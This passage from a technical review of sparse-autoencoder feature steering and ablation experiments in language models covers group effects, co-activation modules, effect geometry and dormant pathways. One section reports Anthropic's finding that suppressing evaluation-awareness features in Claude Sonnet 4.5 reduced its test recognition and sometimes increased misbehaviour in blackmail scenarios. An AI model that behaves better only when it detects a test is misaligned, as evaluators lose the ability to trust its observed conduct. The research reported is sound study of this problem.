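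It flagged 7 of 72 answers under joint suppression (9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8% to 18.7%) and 6 of 2,400 under random directions (0.25%, interval 0.11% to 0.54%). Three of the six answers flagged under random directions contained only ordinary text in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", and none of those flagged under joint suppression did, so the true gap is wider. On the recipe prompt alone, it flagged 4 of 12 answers under joint suppression and 2 of 400 under random directions. A change of this size in a random direction does not usually produce placeholder text.

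The evidence that the effect requires a group of features is weaker. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at the same distortion produced 1 flagged answer in 90, about a ninth of the rate for joint suppression. However, the two confidence intervals overlap, and the comparison is based on eight flagged answers in total.

The detector also looks for only one kind of damage, the placeholder pattern. A second detector, which flags very short answers and long runs of a repeated word or character, caught 4.2% of answers under joint suppression and 8.5% under random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed five other groups of three features active on practical prompts, with the same strength and almost the same combined length. None of the 360 answers contained the placeholder pattern, but the second detector flagged between 8% and 54% of them, depending on the group. Suppressing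 the original three features therefore causes a distinctive failure, but practical answers don't seem to depend on them more than on other features.

The way the features were suppressed also raises doubt about whether they are jointly necessary. On average, the philosophy feature was only about 12 units more active on the introspective answers used to rank it than on practical ones. If its decoder direction has length one, as is usual, subtracting 500 removes roughly 40 times that difference. A feature for philosophy of mind probably contributes little to a soup recipe, so setting it to zero would barely change the activation there. The experiment shows what happens when an edit pushes three directions far below their normal values, but testing whether recipes need the features' normal contributions would require setting all three to zero.

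Amplification had a similar result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added all three features at a strength of 500, words such as "consciousness" and "reality" appeared in 88.9% of the practical answers. Adding the philosophy feature alone at 500 produced such words in none of them. But at 1,000, which gives about the same distortion as the joint edit, the philosophy feature alone produced them in 55.6% of practical answers. Adding all three still had a larger effect, but most of the original difference came from the size of the edit. The text was poor in both cases, with lexical diversity, based on the share of distinct words in an answer, at less than 40% of normal.

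They repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three features chosen for each model. In the table, "degenerate" means flagged by the second detector, and a dash means they did not report a run at that size.

| Model and edit | What was counted | Three features | One feature, same size | Random directions, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppression | Placeholder text, all prompts | 7 of 72 | 1 of 90 | 6 of 2,400 |
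| Qwen, amplification | Philosophical words, practical prompts | 32 of 36 | 25 of 45 | – |
| Gemma, amplification | Degenerate, practical prompts | 21 of 36 | – | 2 of 120 |
| Llama, suppression | Degenerate, practical prompts | 5 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 0 of 120 |

In all three models, pushing along the chosen features did damage that random pushes of the same size mostly did not. The difference between pushing three features and pushing one was less consistent. In Llama, one feature at matched size reduced lexical diversity about as much as the group did, to 27% of normal compared with 30%. Amplifying the group in Llama reduced diversity to 42%, while amplifying the single feature reduced it only to 79%. Gemma has no comparison at exactly matched size, but pushing a single feature slightly further than the group made 39% of practical answers degenerate, compared with 58% for the group.

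Llama provides the best evidence of the three about the SAE itself, because only its SAE was trained on the chat model that the experiment steered. The other two SAEs were trained on the models' base versions, before chat training. The Llama result makes it unlikely that this mismatch explains why feature directions do more damage than random ones.

The grid also showed that one feature can have different effects at different strengths, so a label based on one strength may describe only part of what the feature does. Qwen disclaimed human feelings or described itself as an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the self-disclaimer feature at a strength of 500 lowered this to 34.4%, and the model adopted a contemplative voice instead, though most of these answers became repetitive. In Gemma, subtracting a feature with a similar label at a strength of 200 reduced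 disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers written mainly as "we" from 6% to 100%. This example is cleaner because the text was almost as varied as usual.

It isn't clear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance and found no convincing further case. But the screen had little chance of finding a coherent switch, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. The screen also exposed a problem with a common measure of coherence, which is how predictable the steered text is to the unedited model. Repetitive text scores better on this measure than a coherent change of voice because it is easier to predict.

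Apart from some additional introspective prompts, all these steering tests used the same few prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked the six main ones by hand. Twelve answers to one prompt are also weaker evidence than answers to 12 different prompts, and the confidence intervals for the placeholder counts don't account for this. The features came from one phenomenon, the narrow vocabulary of answers to introspective questions. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and no human raters judged the text.

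### Modules found by co-activation

Choosing features by their labels or rankings can miss the groups that a model uses. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead grouped features by when they were active. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with 16,384 features at each layer, and tested three kinds of question: facts about countries, translations of single words, and verb changes such as forming the past tense.

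For each prompt, they kept the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if the features' activity had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They then discarded features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because these are too general. They treated each remaining linked group as a module, ablated it, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect.

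Deng and colleagues chose by hand which modules represented which country, word or relation. For countries and their facts, the modules largely stayed the same from prompt to prompt, so the researchers kept only the features that recurred. Published descriptions of individual features did not reliably indicate what a module represented. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. The researchers therefore relied partly on how ablating a module changed the model's answers.

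The prompt about China's capital shows how selective these changes could be. Gemma gives "Beijing" a probability of 97% when it is unedited. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China module, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, so the model still named capitals but no longer China's. When they ablated the capital-city module instead, the top answers were "the" and "China", and "Beijing" fell to 6.4%.

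They could also replace one module with another by ablating the first and amplifying the second. With the China and capital modules ablated and the Nigeria and language modules amplified, the model answered "English". The table gives the average success rates, measured on prompts worded differently from those used to find the modules.

| Type of question | Replace country or word | Replace relation | Replace both |
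|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two replacements succeeded independently, both should work about 89% of the time for country facts, and the observed rate was almost exactly that. For translation, both should work about 74% of the time, but the observed rate was lower, so combining the edits made them less reliable. Replacing the relation failed for every verb when the target was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Some verb modules may also have represented something other than the verb. When Deng and colleagues steered past-tense questions towards "sink", the model sometimes answered "sought" or "slid", which suggests the module represented words beginning with "s".

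For country facts, they repeated the experiment with only the most influential feature from each module. The success rates fell from 96% to 83%, 93% to 83%, and 90% to 75%. This is good evidence that a module captures more of a concept than any one feature. But a single feature was enough in most cases, so the results do not show that a module's features are jointly necessary. Ablating a whole module is also a larger edit than ablating one feature, and the steering-grid results show how much of an apparent group effect can come from the size of the edit.

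Features can be active together without working together. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so a chain of highly correlated features may be a single signal that the SAE at each layer detects. Ablating the features separately and in combination would show whether later layers need several distinct contributions.

The unedited model answered every question correctly. The country modules were fairly specific. Ablating them left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verb questions, and reduced it to 93% on translation. Ablating the translation modules reduced accuracy to 83% on other translations and left it at 100% on the other two types of question. The verb modules were much less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three types of question. These figures show that a group can cover a concept well and still leave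 most other answers unchanged, but they do not show that a group is more specific than its best single feature.

Most of this evidence comes from one small model and only 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs. Deng and colleagues think a simple rule could replace their manual selection by keeping the most influential features that recur across all prompts about a concept. Such a rule would make it easier to compare modules with random groups of the same size.

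### Steering groups in commercial models

Anthropic has steered groups of features in much larger models to investigate whether the models behave differently when they recognise a test, including in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became more active over the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that such features also responded to emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

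When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. According to Transformer, the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The increase in misbehaviour suggests that recognising a test contributed to good behaviour, but only to the extent that it exceeds the increase from steering unrelated features equally strongly. Suppressing the features together also cannot show whether one of them accounts for the result or several are needed together.

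Group tests are also needed when training changes many features at once. Anthropic compared features in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 with those in the final model. On blackmail scenarios, a feature for narrative storytelling was among those that rose most. Features for refusing harmful instructions, for harmful content in quoted requests and for the AI's own artificial nature were among those that fell most. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories, though it calls the significance unclear. Suppressing the storytelling feature alone would be a weak test of this idea, because the other features would stay at their new levels.

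## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Tests of single features and of groups usually report an average over prompts, which can hide opposite effects. Suppose ablating one feature changes the logit of "France" by −1 on each of four prompts, and ablating another changes it by −3, −3, −3 and +5. Both average −1, but the first feature supports "France" on every prompt, while the second supports it on three and suppresses it on the fourth. Hoang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect on a model's behaviour.

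Effects can also differ without being opposite. If an ablation lowers only the logit for "apple" on one prompt and only the logit for "car" on another, the average shows a moderate drop in both, which happened on neither prompt. To detect this, an experimenter has to record the changes in all the logits on each prompt and compare them across prompts.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Hoang and colleagues test whether a feature has the same effect in every context using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They ablate the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active. Each ablation gives a vector of logit changes, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. They scale each vector to length one, which keeps the relative changes across tokens but removes their overall size. Then they test whether the vectors share a direction, lie within a space of a few dimensions,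 or do neither.

Their score for directional agreement is

C_ray = Σ (vᵢ · vₖ) / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of contexts, v₁ to vₙ are the scaled vectors, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different contexts. The score is therefore the average cosine similarity between two of the feature's effects. If ablating the feature always moves the logits in the same proportions, the score is 1. For the feature with changes of −3, −3, −3 and +5, if no other logit moves, three pairs of effects agree perfectly and three are exactly opposite, so the score is 0.

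A feature needs a score of at least 0.80 to count as having a single direction. This threshold is strict enough that a feature whose 64 effects all lie along one line fails if just four of them point the opposite way.

Hoang and colleagues test the features that fail for three other patterns, in a fixed order: effects along one line in both directions, effects in a few separate clusters of directions, and effects within a space of at most eight dimensions. If none of these fits, they label the geometry "diffuse" when the effects spread over many dimensions and "undefined" when the effects fit no description.

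If the rest of the network were affine, every feature would score exactly 1, because each ablation removes a positive multiple of the same decoder direction. A lower score therefore means that later layers respond to that direction differently in different contexts.

### Results for Gemma-2-2B

Hoang and colleagues applied the method to three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, all at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, roughly halfway through the model. They studied two kinds of feature. The first kind helps the model work with whatever the prompt contains. They looked for such features in four tasks:

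- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence
- giving the label that the prompt has assigned to certain trigger words
- completing rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after seeing examples in the prompt.

Translation is a mixed case because the answer also depends on vocabulary the model learned in training. For each task, Hoang and colleagues kept the features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly.

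This gave 239 features across the four tasks and three dictionaries. Of these, 159 had undefined geometry, 74 were diffuse, 3 had effects in a space of a few dimensions and 3 had effects along a single direction. The total counts some features more than once. In the TopK dictionary, for example, four of the five features for the copying task were also among the nine for the labelling task.

The second kind of feature carries facts the model learned in training. A trained mask selected these features for their part in changing a city's country on RAVEL. The table covers those with at least eight usable contexts, but leaves out 26 whose effects either pointed in both directions along one line or fell into a few clusters.

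| Dictionary | Eligible features | Single direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

Single directions therefore made up between 0.06% and 1.2% of the eligible features. Clean reversals, in which a feature's effects point in opposite directions along one line, were just as rare. There were 14 in all three dictionaries. Most features' effects varied in more complicated ways than in the "France" example.

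Single directions are rare however we interpret the undefined cases, because those features also failed the single-direction test. Their rarity does depend on the threshold, since a feature with an average similarity of 0.6 fails even though its effects have much in common. The scaling also gives tiny effects as much weight as large ones. In a check of their calculations, Hoang and colleagues ran the model in a number format with only two or three significant digits. If they used the same format throughout, the measured directions of very weak effects could be partly rounding error.

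Between 14% and 36% of factual features had effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the features for copying and rule-following. Part of this difference may come from the number of contexts. Eight vectors cannot span more than eight dimensions, so a factual feature with only eight usable contexts could pass the eight-dimensional test even if its effects were unrelated. The copying and rule-following features were active on nearly every prompt, so it was easy to find the full 64 contexts for them.

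### A consistent role without a fixed direction

Features without a consistent output direction can still have a large effect on the model's accuracy. Hoang and colleagues set all the features they had selected for a task to zero at the final token, keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they ablated 20 random groups of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly. The table gives the model's accuracy after each edit, with the average for the random groups in brackets. The unedited model answered all these prompts correctly.

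| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Invented rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

In all 12 cases, Hoang and colleagues found that setting the selected features to zero reduced accuracy more than zeroing random groups did on average. This tests the features' normal contributions more directly than Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, which pushed three features far below their usual values. The results do not show which individual features are necessary. They also do not show that each group affects only the task it was selected for, because Hoang and colleagues measured accuracy only on that task.

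In the copying task, a feature can have a consistent role but no fixed output direction. One prompt contains the words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five, so the correct continuation is "enlarged". On another prompt, the correct continuation is a different random word. A feature that helps the model find the earlier occurrence should make "enlarged" more likely on the first prompt and the other word more likely on the second.

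Suppose that ablating this feature always lowers the logit of the correct word by 2 and changes nothing else. If the readout is the logits of a fixed set of words, the effects on two prompts with different answers are at right angles, and C_ray is 0 when every prompt has a different answer. If the readout is instead defined by its role in the task, as the logit of whichever word is correct on that prompt, the change is −2 every time and the target share is always 1. The same ablations therefore look completely inconsistent under the first definition and perfectly consistent under the second.

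Hoang and colleagues borrow a distinction from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or a pointer to where that value is stored. They call features for copying and rule-following "pointer-like" and factual features "value-like". A low C_ray is therefore not evidence that a pointer-like feature lacks a coherent function. It does make the feature less useful for steering, because turning the feature up does not make the same words more likely in every context.

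This explanation works less well for factual features, which we might expect to promote the same words in every context. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France could make other countries or other languages more likely, depending on the prompt's wording. They did not test this interpretation of the results separately.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If some features have more consistent effects than others, it would help to know which ones before running thousands of tests. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Duan steered each feature by adding its decoder direction once, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it weakly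 or not at all, and some were chosen at random.

Duan scored each feature in two ways. Stability measures how closely the effect in each context matches the feature's average effect:

stability = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

Here Δᵢ is the vector of logit changes in context i, Δ̄ is the average of these vectors, and cos is cosine similarity. An absolute version ignores the sign of each cosine. For changes of −3, −3, −3 and +5, the signed score is 0.5 but the absolute score is 1, so the absolute version cannot detect reversals.

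Collateral spread measures how widely the edit disturbs a later layer:

collateral spread = average number of later features that change by more than 0.05 / average length of Δᵢ

The later features come from a second SAE, one to four layers further on. Unlike causal specificity, Duan's score has no intended target. Steering a baseball feature could raise a later baseball feature, and that would also count as collateral.

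Duan then tried to predict the scores from properties that can be measured without steering. Geometry covers the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and crowding (how similar the feature's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours'). Co-activation covers how many other features tend to be active with the feature and how varied they are. A combined set added statistics such as how often the feature is active, along with its direct effect on the logits, but left out how strongly it activates. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for features not used in the fitting. The collateral columns use the number of later features that changed, without dividing by the length of the effect. A dash marks figures Duan does not give.

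| Model | Stability: co-activation | Stability: geometry | Stability: combined | Collateral: co-activation | Collateral: geometry | Collateral: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.37 | 0.45 | – | 0.54 | 0.63 |

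The combined predictions were moderately good, but the most useful property varied from model to model, so a rule that works on one may fail on another. In GPT-2 Small, crowded features tended to disturb more later features (correlation 0.47). In Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor of collateral was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits. In Gemma, the length of the encoder vector best predicted signed stability.

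Co-activation was a weak predictor by itself, except for stability in Llama after Duan adjusted for the size of the effect and the feature's usual activity. There it did slightly better than geometry, with a correlation of 0.21 compared with 0.15. The weak results are little evidence about whether features interact, because Duan measured a feature's usual co-activation, not which other features were active when Duan steered it. A feature that is usually active with a typical number of others could still depend heavily on one of them.

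Duan also tested whether the predictions could help someone choose features. For each model, Duan ranked features not used in the fitting, then steered on new passages with those predicted to be cleanest and messiest. In GPT-2 Small, the predicted-clean features were more stable than the predicted-messy ones (0.61 compared with 0.54) and had less collateral spread (3.5 compared with 4.0), though the difference in spread is not significant under the stricter correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, the predicted-clean features were clearly better only on stability (0.88 compared with 0.80), and in Llama only on collateral spread (0.21 compared with 0.28).

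The screening barely worked in Gemma. Collateral spread was 0.43 for the predicted-clean features and 0.45 for the predicted-messy ones. The predicted-clean features were also slightly less stable, though this difference could be chance. Absolute stability was essentially unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.03. There may have been little stability to predict, since the groups Duan steered had an average signed stability of at most 0.10. If Duan steered each feature on all 256 new passages, even unrelated effects of equal size would score about 0.06, because each effect is part of the average it is compared with.

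Some of the Llama results also depended on the choice of dictionary. When Duan replaced the SAE of about 32,000 features with one of about 128,000, the combined predictors still worked, but the features chosen with them were no longer significantly better on either of Duan's main measures.

Stability scores differ greatly between models. They were highest in Pythia, where only one layer followed the edit, and lower in GPT-2 Small, where four did. In Gemma and Llama, where 13 and 15 layers followed the edit, absolute stability was only about 0.2. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that effects are usually less additive at earlier layers. But the four models also differ in size, dictionary and number of test passages, so the number of layers after the edit may not be the cause.

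Crowded features may be easier to steer but less specific. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In two chat-trained Gemma-2 models, crowded features tended to need less strength. At layer 20, the correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in the 2-billion-parameter model and −0.55 in the 9-billion-parameter one. It disappeared at the deepest layer they tested in the smaller model. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour. If so, choosing the most responsive features may mean choosing less specific ones, but this is a guess because the study did not measure side effects.

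### What differs between contexts

Contexts differ in more than their active features, so these studies do not establish that active features change one another's effects. In the copying task, each prompt contains different random words, so attention brings different information to the final token. The strength of the ablated feature also varies. A large ablation may take an MLP unit across a threshold that a smaller one does not reach, and so change the logits in different proportions. Duan avoided the variation in strength by adding the same vector every time, but the passages still differed in wording, subject and other ways.

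All these differences appear somewhere in the network's activity, so one could describe them all as differences in active features. The claim that two features at the same layer and token interact is narrower. To establish it, an experimenter has to change one of the features while keeping the prompt the same.

Ma and colleagues kept the prompt the same in their subset tests, and at late layers the features' combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that much of the variation Hoang and colleagues found comes from other differences between prompts. The comparison is loose, however, because Ma and colleagues used different models, mostly edited later layers, and measured one readout per behaviour instead of every logit.

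A direct test would combine the two designs by ablating the same feature against many backgrounds on each prompt, then calculating C_ray both within each prompt and across prompts. The other features at that token would be the main cause of a low score across prompts if the score were also low within prompts, but not if it were near 1 within each prompt.

### Features that steer reliably

Carefully chosen features can steer a model much more reliably than these results might suggest. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAE features had done worse than simple alternatives. They suspected that poor labels were partly to blame, so they labelled features using Stack Exchange posts, which are tagged by their writers with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by comparing how often each feature was active in posts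 with and without the tag. They then dropped features with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

To test each match, Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the feature in Gemma-2-9B and gave the model 20 ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. They chose the clamping strength separately for each feature, using different answers from the ones they scored.

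Steering with features from several Stack Exchange forums scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting the model to include the concept scored better overall, but steering nearly matched it on the concept rating alone. The steering scores were only modestly lower when Jørgensen and Hansen skipped the check on whether a feature affected the output. A good label based on activity alone can therefore be a useful guide to what a feature does.

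These results are compatible with single output directions being rare. A model steered towards baseball might mention pitchers in one answer and innings in another. Both answers would get the top score for the concept, even though the logits would change in different directions. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 features, so their results show that some features are reliable but not that a typical feature is. They also averaged over 20 instructions, so a feature that always failed on the same few could still score well.

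*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several methods for choosing features to steer sentiment in Gemma-2-2B. All the methods gave high ranks to the features whose directions were closest to that of a linear sentiment classifier. Some low-ranked features were also close to it, possibly because the SAE had split one concept into several features.

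The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives SAE steering a mixed rating for reliability and a positive one for specificity. It bases the specificity rating on the control steering offers over individual features, but such control doesn't show that a feature's effects are limited to what its label describes.

The strength of an edit may also affect how consistent a feature looks. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features at values between 100 and 575, while Duan added only one unit of a feature's direction. A very strong edit may have the same effect in every context because it overwhelms the other features the prompt activates. Reliable steering at that strength is therefore weak evidence that the feature has a consistent effect at its normal activation levels.

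## When the test itself pushes the network outside its normal range

Clamping a feature far above its usual strength can create an activation that no ordinary text produces. Milder edits can do this too. An ablation may remove a feature but leave other features active that normally appear only with it, and steering may add a feature where it never occurs. Each feature's value may then be ordinary even though the combination is new to the network. Later layers still respond, but their response may be weak evidence of how the network processes ordinary text.

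### Two features that always occur together

Suppose two features, A and B, are both at strength 2 on half of all prompts and both at 0 on the other half. The target readout equals the strength of B and does not depend on A. The only side readout is a unit that outputs A − B − 0.5 when this is positive and zero otherwise. A and B are equal on every ordinary prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them.

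| Edit | A and B before | A and B after | Change in target | Change in side unit | Combination occurs naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set B to zero | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | −2 | 1.5 | No |
| Set B to its average | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | −1 | 0.5 | No |
| Set both to zero | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 | Yes |
| Add 2 to A | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | No |

Ablating B alone gives B a target share of 2 / (2 + 1.5), or 0.57, although the side unit never responds to ordinary text. Ablating both features gives a share of 1, because the resulting combination occurs on half of the network's prompts. But the joint ablation doesn't show which of the two features the target depends on, so the experimenter can't isolate B while keeping the activation natural.

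The side effect is real, and anyone who plans to steer with A needs to know about it. But it does not show that A or B drives the side unit when the network reads ordinary text.

### Choosing a replacement value

The usual replacement values for an ablated feature all keep the prompt's other features at the edited site, but they ask different questions.

| New value | What the experiment asks | How the result can be unnatural |
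|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the feature contributes nothing? | Its usual companions stay on |
| Average over reference prompts | What happens if the feature carries no information about this prompt? | The feature may never take this value |
| Value from a random prompt | What happens if the feature's value is unrelated to this prompt? | The value may not fit the other features |
| Value from a matched prompt | What happens if the feature behaves as it does when one detail of the prompt is different? | Other features that depend on that detail stay the same |
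| Constant that gives the lowest loss | How well can the network do if the feature never varies? | The feature may never take this value |

Much of the debate about these options concerns whole attention heads and MLPs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for such a component. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that when zero is an unusual output for a component, it can itself send a strong signal to later components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cut models down to the parts needed for one task, found that zero ablation was too aggressive and required keeping more components to maintain performance.

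SAE features are different because their most common value is zero, so setting one to its average can be more unusual than setting it to zero. For example, a feature that is active at strength 10 on 1% of tokens has an average of 0.1, a value it may never take.

Replacing a feature's value with an average or a value from another prompt also removes less information than setting it to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these replacements delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt is a sentence like the one about Mary and John, a feature for English text keeps roughly its usual value, so the experiment can't show whether the task needs that feature.

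When an experimenter replaces the values of several features, it also matters whether the new values come from the same prompt. If A's value comes from one random prompt and B's from another, half of the results are combinations that never occur. Taking both values from one prompt avoids this. Patching the entire activation also replaces the background at that layer and token, though the other tokens still come from the original prompt.

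### Observational scores and steering effects

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, then steer or ablate them. In the example, A and B track the target equally well, but only B affects it.

More data from ordinary prompts wouldn't show how changing A alone affects the target. A and B are always equal on those prompts, so if the target is B + c(A − B), it has the same value whatever the number c is. Adding 1 to A alone would change the target by c, which could be large or small, positive or negative.

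Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. The span of the observed activations is all the directions that can be built from differences between them. If the average edit has any component outside that span, we cannot determine the size or even the sign of its effect from the observations alone. The proof assumes we have no other knowledge that would rule out some of the possible responses.

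They then measured how wrong predictions from ordinary activity can be. They used one SAE for each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and took measurements on 1,755 others. The readout was the log-probability of the correct answer. For each feature, they fitted a straight line relating this readout to the activation's component along the feature's decoder direction at the final token, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length. The slope predicts how much the readout will change per unit of steering.

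For features chosen for their large slopes, the predicted change was typically 130 to 400 times the actual change, depending on the model. A feature's slope includes the effect of everything that varies with the feature, including activity at other tokens, whereas steering changes only one direction. For features chosen with a more elaborate importance score, slopes were still typically 22 to 36 times the gradient, which is the rate at which the readout changes under a very small edit.

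Guo and colleagues ablated single features and checked whether the slope and the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect. Among ablations that had any effect, the slope was correct in only 17–35% of cases and the gradient in 91–97%. They counted a prediction of zero as wrong, which lowers the slope's figures. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the slope's predictions were near zero even though the gradient predicted an effect, mostly because the feature never fired at the final token. In Llama, such cases made up only 4% of the ablations, but the slope was still correct only 35% of the time, though this figure is based on few features.

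These errors can affect which features a researcher picks. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient identified the candidate with the largest steering effect 16 times, while the size of the slope did so once.

Guo and colleagues also found that typically 99.94% to 99.97% of the length of the average steering edit lay outside the span of the observed activations. A high figure is expected with so few prompts. Each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences between them spanned at most ten dimensions. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space would have about 99.8% of its length outside any ten-dimensional subspace. The figure applies to this evaluation, not to every activation the models can produce. More prompts would reduce it, except for features that always occur together.

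Researchers with access to the network can study its behavior outside its ordinary activity by calculating the gradient or making the edit. For very small steering steps, the gradient matched the actual effect almost exactly. It still had the right sign for nearly all features when the step equaled the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. Knowing an edit's effect still doesn't establish that the network uses the same route on ordinary text.

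### Dormant pathways

An edit can produce the expected answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when an experimenter patches a direction, that is, replaces the activation's component along that direction with its value from another prompt.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns x. The first value is disconnected, because it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches the direction halfway between the first two values' axes, replacing the component along it with the one from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output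 becomes 5. The patched direction seems to carry the input, but the unpatched network carries it through the third value. The patch changes the output because the first value differs between the two runs, and patching moves half of that difference into the dormant second value.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the intended answer. The patches came from prompts with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

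| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

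Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how activity is distributed across a network, and they argue that there is no reason to expect ordinary activity to vary only in directions that later layers use. They also consider a direction that changes 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that three components with effects of that size would together change the answer. Many single-feature tests also measure shifts in logits too small to change the answer, so the case remains relevant to them.

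Wu and colleagues also object to the check itself, calculating that it would reject even the toy network's third value, which plainly carries the input. Removing that direction's disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The output is too low because patching a direction requires a vector of length one, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their point. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

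Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may do no more than make the network return one answer.

### Harmless and harmful departures

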